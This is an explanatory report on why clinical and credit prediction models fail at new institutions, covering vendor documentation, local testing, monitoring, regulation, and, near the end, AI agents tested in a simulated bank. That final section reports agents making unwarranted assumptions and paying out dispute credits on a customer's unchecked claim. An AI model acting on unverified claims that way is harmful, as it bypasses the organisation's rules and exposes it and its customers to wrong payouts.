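### What a hospital or bank can read

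A model card is a short document describing a model's purpose, training data and measured performance. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 for machine learning in general. A year later, Sendak and others at Duke proposed Model Facts, a label for clinicians who use a model. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) counts 49 distinct items of information in the model card format and 37 in Model Facts. Ten of the Model Facts items concern the intended use.

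Vendors also document their models. Epic provides a "model brief" for each of its models, which Lu and colleagues compare to the leaflet in a box of medicine. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised a model as a medical device, a hospital can usually read a public summary of the evidence, often written by the manufacturer. Some models also have independent validation reports, such as Michigan's 2021 test of Epic's first sepsis model. A bank may have less to read, because vendors of credit models can withhold the code, the data or the method.

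### What one vendor's documents contained

Lu and colleagues audited the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models as of March 2021. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 distinct items. Four reviewers then looked for each item in each brief, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the most complete contained 47%.

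The reviewers were generous. One item asked how developers had tested the model in a new setting before deployment, and a brief got credit for it if it merely told the hospital to contact a support representative. On the other hand, few developers could supply everything on such a long list, which includes 28 different measures of performance. It matters more which items were missing:

| Information | Problem it could expose | Epic briefs that included it |
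|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model predicts | A label the hospital doesn't want, such as cost instead of illness | All |
| How the outcome labels were assigned | Labels that depend on billing habits or clinicians' suspicions | 3 of 11 |
| Setting of the training data and of use | Patients unlike the hospital's own | All |
| How clinicians should use the output | A different decision from the one the hospital has to make | All |
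| Model coefficients or a map of influential inputs | Reliance on staff actions, such as antibiotic orders | 1 of 12 |
| External validation | Lower accuracy at other hospitals | 4 of 12 |
| Performance by subgroup | Poor results for patients who are common at the new hospital | 4 of 12 |
| Amount of missing data | Inputs that the hospital records more or less often | 1 of 12 |
| Calibration plot | Probabilities that are too high or too low | None |
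| How to update or locally tune the model | No way to adapt it | 5 of 12 |

Epic explained well what its models were for, but gave much less evidence of how they performed at other hospitals. The dates of the training data also matter. For example, a hospital considering a model of respiratory illness would want to know whether the training records came from before April 2020, when COVID-19 got its own diagnosis code.

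Every brief defined the outcome, but a definition can leave out the details that cause problems. A hospital that knew only that Epic's first model predicted sepsis would have had little to object to. If it also knew that the label came from billing codes and the onset time from clinicians' interventions, it could have raised both of Singh's objections without looking at patient records.

The sepsis brief contained 71% of the applicable items in Duke's Model Facts format, close to the average of 74% across the 12 briefs. The model still ranked patients poorly at Michigan, so a fairly complete brief does not guarantee that a model will work well at another hospital.

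More detail doesn't always help, either. Lu and colleagues point out that results by subgroup can't reveal a biased outcome measure. The care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. A reader would have learned more from knowing that the algorithm predicted next year's costs and that hospitals used it to find people who needed extra care. Those facts raise the question of whether spending is a good measure of illness. But the researchers still needed patient records to find out how far spending diverged from illness, and for which patients.

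### Figures that a hospital can convert

Eight of the 12 briefs gave a PPV, five gave sensitivity and only one gave specificity. This is an awkward selection for a hospital elsewhere, because PPV changes with prevalence. The hospital can still adapt the vendor's PPV if it knows the sensitivity at the same threshold and the prevalence in the vendor's test data. Rearranging the PPV formula gives

1 − specificity = sensitivity × prevalence × (1 − PPV) / (PPV × (1 − prevalence))

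Suppose a vendor reports a PPV of 47% and a sensitivity of 0.80, from a test in which 10% of patients had sepsis. Then

1 − specificity = 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.53 / (0.47 × 0.90) = 0.10

The specificity is therefore 0.90. A hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis can put these values into the original formula and calculate an expected PPV of about 14%. If the vendor leaves out the prevalence, the hospital can't do this calculation and may assume that nearly half of its alerts will be correct.

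Sensitivity and specificity may also change at the new hospital, but the calculation still lets the hospital separate the drop in PPV that prevalence alone would cause from any further drop it finds in its own test.

After discussing an early version of the audit with Lu and colleagues, Epic's data scientists expanded the briefs to include confidence intervals, their method for filling in missing data and more detail about the algorithms. The audit covered only one vendor, but omissions like these are common in scientific papers too. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 164 published models in which only 12% had external validation.

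### How many cleared devices report testing at several sites

The share of FDA summaries of AI devices that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that described a prospective test, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases, stayed at around 10%. These figures come from *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract details from 1,227 summaries, covering nearly all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by July 2025.

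The language model's errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise, since people who checked 78 of the devices agreed with it about multi-site testing 90% of the time. However, some manufacturers may have tested at several sites without mentioning it, so part of the rise could reflect fuller reporting instead of more testing.

A mention of several sites is also weak evidence that a device will work at another hospital. If the same sites supplied the training data, the test isn't an external validation. A pooled result can make a device look better than it is at any one site, as happened with the pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on data from two hospitals. A buyer would need the separate results for each site to notice this.

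*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the devices at the time of authorisation. For another quarter of the devices, it found an explicit statement that no such studies had been done. Fewer than a third of the clinical studies gave data by sex. A newer count of devices cleared by December 5, 2025, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 to registered prospective trials and three to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. Neither count shows how many devices were tested at several sites, so Li and colleagues' figure of just over 50% is the most useful for judging transfer.

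Many of the prediction tools in hospital record systems don't go through FDA device review, according to Nonalgorithmic's health policy blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). For those tools, a hospital depends more on what the vendor chooses or has to disclose.

### The US disclosure rule and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, made disclosure about predictive tools a condition of certification.

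From January 2025, developers whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, called source attributes. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists external validation as one of these attributes. In 2021, only a third of the Epic briefs had described external validation. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools.

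HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the rule defined predictive tools broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations, whatever its purpose or level of risk. The rule applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, so it did not cover every model a hospital might build or buy.

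In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement in a rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 criteria instead of 34, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still ends the 31 disclosures, as proposed, and also removes the risk management duty.

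HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US government's audit office. As of early December, the disclosure duty is still formally in place but will end within weeks. After that, hospitals will have to ask vendors for these facts unless vendors provide them voluntarily.

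ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the disclosures cost.

### Who uses the information

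It is plausible that clinicians rarely opened the cards. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night has to decide whether to call a doctor and won't have time to read about the training data.

But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar argument. The objection is a good one because these teams deal with most of the problems when a model moves. They decide whether to buy it, which threshold to use and whether to fine-tune it, usually before any clinician sees a score. How often clinicians open a card during care is therefore poor evidence of whether the hospital uses the information.

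Purchasing teams may not use the documentation, however. Lu and colleagues could not assess which items help a hospital decide whether to deploy a model. A study of purchasing decisions would be more informative than a count of clicks, because it could check whether the documented facts had led a team to reject a model, choose another threshold or ask for a local test.

### Documents as a guide to testing

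The best argument for documentation is that local testers can use it to decide what to test. A hospital has to know the developer's label before it can check whether poor results come from a statistical shift or a goal mismatch. If antibiotic orders are among the inputs, the hospital can repeat the test using only scores from before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did at Michigan. With a list of units and database fields, staff can look for conversion errors before they run the model.

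The developer's documentation has to be specific to reveal a failure. With sepsis models, the definition of the illness and the method of counting can each change the AUROC considerably. If a vendor gives only "AUROC 0.85", a hospital that finds 0.70 can't tell whether the model has failed or the two tests measured different things.

### Can documents make a vendor answerable?

Documentation also helps a hospital hold a vendor to its claims. Epic had reported its own AUROC for its first sepsis model, so Michigan's low result was also a shortfall from the company's figures. Epic replied partly by citing the tuning it expected hospitals to do. A document that specified the label, the method of counting and the tuning required would make that kind of dispute less likely.

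With the federal requirement ending, Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A contract could also require a minimum result in a local test. Large health systems may be able to insist on these terms, but a small hospital that depends on one record vendor will probably find it harder.

The American Medical Association also wants developers to share responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association has published a brief assigning separate duties to physicians, AI developers and health care organisations. The brief is a professional body's position and doesn't by itself make a vendor liable for a model that does poorly at a new hospital.

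Payment terms can point to a mismatch in goals that performance figures would not show. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, AI vendors in six states help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and part of their pay comes from the savings on denied requests. This gives a vendor a reason to deny more requests than a patient or doctor would want. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinician review. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

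That isn't necessarily the AI's error rate, since a system may be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. It also doesn't prove that the payment terms influenced the AI. But the terms would have given Medicare a reason to check for excessive denials, and only the record of clinicians' decisions could show how often they disagreed with the AI.

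## Which local checks caught the failures?

Researchers found most of the published failures, usually by running a model on records that already existed:

| Failure | Who noticed | Check | How long after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan | Researchers at the University of Michigan | Past local records, with a stricter label than Epic's | About 3 years after release |
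| The same model's scores often rose after clinicians had begun to act | Researchers in Colorado, then Michigan | Timing of scores compared with the first orders | About 1 year, then 6 years after release |
| A care management algorithm overlooked many of the sickest Black patients | Obermeyer and colleagues | Scores compared with illness as well as cost | Already in wide use |
| A pneumonia classifier relied on recognising the hospital | Zech and colleagues | X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data | Research model, not deployed |
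| COVID-19 classifiers relied on markers and shoulder position | DeGrave and colleagues | X-rays from new hospitals, then edited images | Research models, not deployed |
| One US bank's credit model would have lost another bank money | Butaru and colleagues | The other bank's past accounts | Never deployed there |
| A mortgage model predicted less than half of later defaults | Rajan and colleagues | Predictions compared with actual defaults | Research model; defaults took up to 2 years to appear |

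This list is skewed because a hospital that tests a model and rejects it because of the results has little reason to publish them. In every case listed, someone found the problem by looking for it, not through an alarm in the software or a warning from the vendor.

### Tests on past records

In a retrospective test, an institution scores past cases using only the information it had at the time, and compares the scores with what happened. The outcomes are already known, so it can quickly measure ranking, calibration and the number of alerts at any threshold. It can also repeat the test on part of the data, as researchers at Michigan did with Epic's first model when they counted only scores from before the first treatment or test order.

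A test in Scotland exposed a badly placed threshold. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 past screens from a regional breast-screening service. Mia carried the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European Union rules, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of X-ray machine that the service used. It ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. At the vendor's threshold, however, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled.

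After the vendor used some of the local results to calculate a new threshold, the researchers noticed a second problem. At four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date. The image files showed that the service had upgraded each machine's own software at that point. Mia's monthly recall rate would have been 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, while the human readers' rate stayed in roughly the same range. The vendor had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

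Retrospective tests can miss changes that happened after the records were made. They can also overstate a model's performance if the database includes a laboratory result that reached staff hours after the prediction, since the model wouldn't have had it in live use. And they can't show how staff will respond to an alert.

### Silent runs

A silent run addresses the first two of these weaknesses because the model receives live data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past screens and in a silent run. On past screens of 115,973 women at five services in England, the system caught more cancers than the first human reader and recalled slightly more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. They then ran it silently at 12 sites in London in the winter of 2023–24, with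 thresholds based on each service's historical records.

After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one London service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy and aimed to keep it within two percentage points of the human rate. After they adjusted the thresholds, the human rate was 4.7% at both services. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at the first, which just met the target, and to 10% at the second, which missed it by more than three points.

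The system's AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new screens, so it ranked them equally well. Kelly and colleagues attribute the higher recall rate to several changes over the eight years between the two sets of data, including new X-ray machines and a different mix of patients. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those screened on an older Hologic model. The Scottish service also used the Selenia Dimensions, so two companies' programs recalled too many women screened on the same model of machine.

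The London project also revealed practical obstacles that don't affect accuracy. The national screening software could not automatically accept the AI's results, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still used paper to move cases from one reader to the next.

A silent run is a poor way to measure missed cases when the outcome is rare. Kelly and colleagues' run covered 9,266 women, but only 73 had a cancer that screening detected. The run also couldn't show how radiologists would have used the output, because nobody saw it.

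### Local thresholds

An institution can choose a threshold without knowing any outcomes, by picking the score that gives a manageable number of alerts. This controls the workload but doesn't show how many cases the model will miss. With outcomes, the institution can see both. These are the Scottish results for the 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used to set the new thresholds:

| | Women recalled | Cancers caught (of 303) | PPV |
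|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, vendor's threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, local thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

The local thresholds would have avoided about 16,000 recalls and missed 21 more cancers, or one for about every 760 recalls avoided. The vendor's threshold was unusable because it recalled half the women screened, which no service could cope with. But even the local thresholds recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader did.

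The cases used to set a threshold must resemble those the model will be used on. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three programs whose thresholds were set on unrepresentative groups of cancers. Some groups contained only invasive cancers and others only in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. On a normal mix of patients, false positives ranged from 8.9% below the expected rate to 41.8% above it. A hospital that sets a threshold using its most memorable cases could make a similar mistake.

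Programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays have the same problem. The World Health Organization recommended such software in 2021 and advises users to calibrate its threshold locally.

Banks set cut-offs with odds charts, which give the share of borrowers at each score whose loans later go bad. Credit bureaus supply general charts, but the FDIC warns that the odds at a given score vary between banks even when the scores still rank borrowers correctly by risk. The agency expects a bank to draw up its own chart once it has enough history. Moving the cut-off is one of the easiest ways to respond when losses exceed the target.

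### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can correct a poor ranking, which a new threshold can't. But it also produces a new, untested model, so results from other hospitals are weaker evidence of how it will perform. If a hospital has under-diagnosed sepsis in some group of patients, a model fine-tuned on its records may also miss sepsis in that group.

The hospital needs to hold back some recent cases and compare the original and adjusted models on them. The OCC (2011) recommended this comparison to banks in its guidance on model risk, and warned that an adjusted model that does no better than the original probably needs more work before replacing it.

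### How many cases a test needs

A test's precision depends mostly on the number of cases with the outcome. If a model has a sensitivity of p in a test with n such cases, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 200 sepsis cases and a sensitivity of 60%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 200) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. With 50 cases it is about 14 points. To halve the margin, a hospital needs four times as many cases:

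| Sepsis cases | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 60% | Patients needed if 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 10,000 |
| 370 | 55% to 65% | 18,500 |

A hospital that treats 3,000 such patients a year would see 60 cases of sepsis. It would need more than three years of records to collect 200 cases, and by then its equipment or laboratory routine might have changed.

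Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 cancers are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. They need fewer cases than the table suggests because their system caught 91% of the cancers that screening detected, and a proportion close to 100% varies less from sample to sample. They would need that many cancers in each subgroup of women they wanted to check, which means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per subgroup.

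A model's alert rate is much easier to measure than its missed cases, because every patient counts towards the alert rate. One of the London services had screened 1,358 women before its threshold changed, which is enough to measure a recall rate of 11.3% to within about two percentage points. The same service found only 23 cancers in the whole study. An institution can therefore discover within weeks that a model raises too many alerts, but may need years to learn how many cases the model misses.

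### Monitoring after launch

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for US national banks, divides monitoring reports into two kinds. Front-end reports compare new applicants and their scores with those in the development data, using tools such as the population stability index, and are available almost immediately. Back-end reports compare scores with later repayment, so the bank must wait for the loans to age.

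Back-end reports can show losses growing even while a model still ranks accounts correctly. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 originally meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, but later meant only 30.

Losses can also exceed the forecast when the model is working properly. The OCC describes banks that mailed offers to people within a range of scores and found that those with weaker scores were much more likely to accept. Suppose a bank expects 2% of accounts in its stronger group and 6% in its weaker group to go bad, and plans for equal numbers of each, so it expects 4% to go bad overall. If 80% of the people who accept come from the weaker group, the overall rate will be 5.2%, even though the forecast for each group was right. The bank can tell this apart from a failing model by checking each score band separately.

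The OCC also recommended keeping a log of events that might affect a model, such as a change in lending strategy, and noted that many banks had none. Hospitals could use one too. In Scotland, staff could have found the cause of the jump in recalls in a log of machine upgrades.

A hospital that tracked the monthly alert rate would have noticed that jump quickly because the rate nearly tripled. Smaller changes are harder to see. Kelly and colleagues found that both the AI's results and the human readers' varied widely from week to week. Two months of data from two services were also too little to tell whether the system treated different groups of women fairly.

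### When alerts change the outcome

Once staff act on a model's output, they change the outcomes that the hospital would use to judge it. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate unless they receive early treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent run, nobody acts on the flags. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 80 from deteriorating:

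| | Silent run | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model would appear to have become much worse in the monitoring report, although it had helped 40 people. If the hospital then retrained it on these records, the model would learn to rate such patients as low risk and might stop flagging them.

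The error can also be in the opposite direction, as it may have been in Houston, where alerts could prompt the orders that counted towards the definition of sepsis. Banks also distort their own records when they cut the credit limits of flagged customers.

A silent run avoids this distortion but can't continue after launch. A hospital can instead withhold alerts for a random share of patients, as in MetroHealth's trial, and compare the two groups. Withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once staff believe the alerts help.

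### Refusing to score unfamiliar cases

Some models run a check before giving a score. COMPOSER, a sepsis model used at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), looks for unfamiliar patients and faulty data before it estimates a risk. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, which introduced the model, lists unfamiliar patients and different patterns of missing data among the major reasons such models lose accuracy at new sites.

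COMPOSER uses a method called conformal prediction. In its basic form, the developer sets aside a group of reference cases and chooses a measure of how unusual a case is. For each new patient, the program calculates

p = (1 + reference cases at least as unusual as the patient) / (1 + all reference cases)

If 9 of 999 reference cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 10/1,000, or 1%. With a cut-off of 5%, the program gives no score.

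A hospital can also use the refusal rate to detect a difference in its patients or data without waiting for outcomes. If its patients resemble the reference cases, the program will refuse to score about 5% of them. If it refuses 30%, the patients or the data are different.

Leaving unfamiliar patients unscored can't detect a concept shift in which familiar-looking patients have different outcomes, and it can't correct a label or threshold suited to another institution's goal. Staff must also assess the unscored patients without the model's help. Accuracy among the remaining patients may look better only because the hard cases have been excluded, so a hospital should ask how many patients were left unscored and what happened to them.

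After UCSD introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments, in-hospital deaths from sepsis were 17% lower in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The rollout was part of a programme to improve care in the researchers' own health system, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals. It also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding scores for some patients.

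### Why banks wait longer for an answer

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but the OCC noted in 1997 that borrowers' creditworthiness may not become clear until 18 to 24 months after a loan begins. It added that smaller banks may need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to make enough loans for a valid analysis. A small bank that adopted a scorecard in January 2027 might therefore collect its sample by the end of that year and have the results at the end of 2029. The data used to develop the scorecard would usually have been two or three years old already when the bank adopted it.

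A bank has some ways to learn sooner:

- It can score past borrowers using their original applications. This works only for the kinds of people it has already lent to.
- It can track early signs of trouble, such as payments 30 days late in the first few months. The OCC recommended such measures in 2011 as a complement to testing over the full period.
- It can compare the scores with another model's. The FDIC values this as an earlier guide to performance, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.
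- It can study overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's answer. If overrides consistently lead to better results, the model probably needs revision.

None of these replaces the actual repayment record. A bank that expands into a new region has no past borrowers there on whom to test a scorecard. In 1997 the OCC accepted that such a bank might use an existing scorecard as a temporary, second-best tool. It expected the bank to check how well the scorecard suited the new market before launch or soon after, for example within three months.

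### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) used the 2024 edition of the survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least some for accuracy. The share that had tested all or most for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had tested all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%. They also found that 58% monitored all or most of their models after launch.

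Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report a slightly lower figure for accuracy, 66%, probably because they also count hospitals whose models aren't connected to the record system. They found that 47% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them. Another 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

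These figures probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported their own practices, and they could count a test with 50 cases, or one that used the vendor's label without checking it. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology.

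Hospitals that build their own models test them more often than hospitals that rely on models from their electronic health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Testing is also more common at hospitals that have higher profit margins or belong to a health system. Chang and colleagues found less testing at small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals.

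### Should every hospital repeat the tests?

The Scottish and London results strongly support local testing. European approval did not guarantee a usable threshold in Scotland, and no central body could have foreseen the effect of a later upgrade to the local machines. Kelly and colleagues conclude that it isn't safe to assume one threshold will suit every site.

But it is wasteful for hundreds of hospitals to repeat the same investigation, and many can't do it well. The FDIC acknowledges that validation can be expensive for smaller banks but warns that using an untested model can cost more. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* calls for government and industry initiatives to help hospitals that can't do this work well, and the American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*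 recommends more scrutiny for riskier tools and collaboration between health systems.

Hospitals can share the work by testing a model with the same definitions and combining their results. Four hospitals with 50 sepsis cases each would have 200 in total, enough to measure average sensitivity to within about seven points. However, if the model's sensitivity were 75%, 65%, 55% and 45% at the four hospitals, the combined result would be 60%, which might wrongly reassure staff at the hospital with 45%. Sharing works best among similar hospitals that also publish their separate results.

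The cases in this section suggest dividing the checks between a central tester and local sites. A central tester with access to many hospitals' records is best placed to find faults in the model itself. Every customer of Epic's first sepsis model had the same weights and the same label based on billing codes, so one thorough independent test in 2018 could have revealed the problem to hundreds of hospitals. A central test could also reveal that an algorithm predicts cost instead of illness.

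Other faults depend on the site, such as a threshold that doesn't suit the local scanners or an input connected to the wrong field. Each hospital has to look for these itself, but it can catch many of them by running the model silently for a few weeks and counting its alerts. It should repeat the check after any change to the model or the equipment. A small hospital could manage this more easily than a full validation, although it would still depend on others to learn how many cases the model misses.

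### Banks' duty to test the models they buy

Since at least 1997, US bank regulators have expected banks to test the scorecards they buy. Examiners had found banks using scorecards for products, applicants or regions they weren't designed for, without checking whether they worked. The OCC wrote in a bulletin that year that a bank must show that the people whose data went into a model are similar to its own customers. It considered this particularly important for generic scorecards, and treated the vendor's recommended tests as a minimum.

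The OCC and the Federal Reserve extended these expectations to all kinds of models in 2011. "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products," the OCC wrote. A bank was to get evidence from the vendor of how it developed the model, judge whether the data represented the bank's situation, and monitor the model using the bank's own outcomes. If a vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the scores changed, or compare the scores with another model's. The regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

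Regulators have since relaxed these expectations. The OCC (2025) told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with new joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as letter SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin.

The new guidance still describes validation of vendors' models as important. It calls it "sound practice" to understand a vendor's model and its development data, and to check the model's results against actual outcomes. But the regulators state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's letter explains that they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.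 The earlier documents were also guidance, so the legal change is smaller than the change in tone.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This spares smaller banks some expense, but they are also the most likely to depend on generic scorecards. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) does not list the agency's credit card manual among the withdrawn documents. In that manual, the FDIC tells examiners to look closely at banks that trust a vendor's model only because others in the industry accept it.

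The 2026 guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI, but not generative or agentic AI. The regulators left these out because they are new and changing quickly, and said they planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

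## What does this mean for general-purpose agents used in many organisations?

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks using software tools. A hospital might use one to read a patient's record, draft a referral and order a blood test. A bank might use one to answer customers, refund fees and replace lost cards. A few companies supply the underlying models to organisations of every kind, so most organisations that use an agent rely on a model trained elsewhere.

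### How an agent differs from a risk score

Epic trained its first sepsis model on outcomes from three health systems. A general-purpose language model has no comparable source institution, because its developer trains it on text from a huge number of sources. That text probably doesn't include records of which patients at a particular hospital developed sepsis or which borrowers at a particular bank defaulted.

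The organisation therefore has to describe itself to the agent in other ways. It writes instructions, supplies documents such as a refund policy, connects tools that read or change its records, and sets permissions, such as a limit on refunds. The format of the records also matters, because even an agent with perfect instructions can refund the wrong amount if one tool gives balances in cents and another in dollars.

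An agent's mistakes can also take effect sooner. At Duke, a nurse and a doctor considered each high sepsis score before the patient received treatment. If an agent has permission to refund fees, a wrong refund may reach the customer's account before anyone at the bank looks at it.

### Which causes of failure carry over

Most causes of failure in predictive models have a plausible counterpart in agents, but researchers have measured only a few of them:

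| Predictive model | Counterpart in an agent | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients or borrowers | Requests unlike those on which the vendor tested the agent | Analogy |
| Different units, codes or fields | A tool or record that the agent misreads | Analogy |
| Shortcuts, such as a marker on an X-ray | Assumptions about what customers usually mean | Measured in a simulated bank |
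| Scores that echo a doctor's suspicion | Acceptance of whatever the customer says | Measured in a simulated bank |
| An outcome label that the institution doesn't want | Instructions that leave out what the organisation wants | Analogy |
| A threshold that suits another institution | Default habits about when to act, ask or call in a person | Analogy |
| No repayment record for refused applicants | No complaint from customers whom the agent wrongly turned away | Analogy |
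| A scanner upgrade | A new model version, or a different company running the model | Partly measured |

An agent that misreads a field fails for much the same reason as a scorecard with a wrongly connected input. The comparison between a network's shortcuts and an agent's assumptions is looser, because a network that relies on an X-ray marker has learned a false sign of disease, whereas an agent that assumes a customer is asking about credit cards may be right most of the time.

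The direct evidence is also limited because most of the tests below simulate one company or use one hospital's records. They measure how well an agent handles that organisation's rules and data, but not how much worse it does when it moves to another.

### Agents that have to follow a company's rules

τ-Banking is a simulation of customer service at an invented bank, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents about products, procedures and tools. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents. Each of the 97 tasks is a conversation with a customer, whom a second language model plays. The average task requires 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

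In the original tests, the best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and completed 25.5% of the tasks. By December 2026, the top score was 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models less than a point behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The best score roughly doubled in nine months, but the leading agent still fails about half the tasks.

Shi and colleagues also changed how the agents got their information. With no documents, the agents completed about 2% of tasks, so general knowledge of banking was almost useless. With all 698 documents pasted into the instructions, the best result was about 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of tasks when it had to search for documents and 39.7% when the researchers supplied only the ones each task required, so most of its failures had causes other than the search.

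The researchers used language models to sort the failures by cause. In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unwarranted assumption. For example, one customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents recommended credit cards without checking whether the customer meant another kind of account. About 14.5% involved products whose terms affect one another. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, but many agents handled a customer's two requests without accounting for that rule. In about 4%, the agent accepted the customer's claim without checking it. One customer said the bank had approved all of their disputes, and many agents paid out the credits although the system showed that a dispute was still under review.

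Agents do better in some older tests of the same type. In the airline version, the agent must follow a policy manual while changing bookings and issuing refunds. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* lists a top score of 56% among models released up to August 2025. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 leading a later version of the test with 79.9% in October 2026. In telecom support, Claude Opus 4.6 has reached 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

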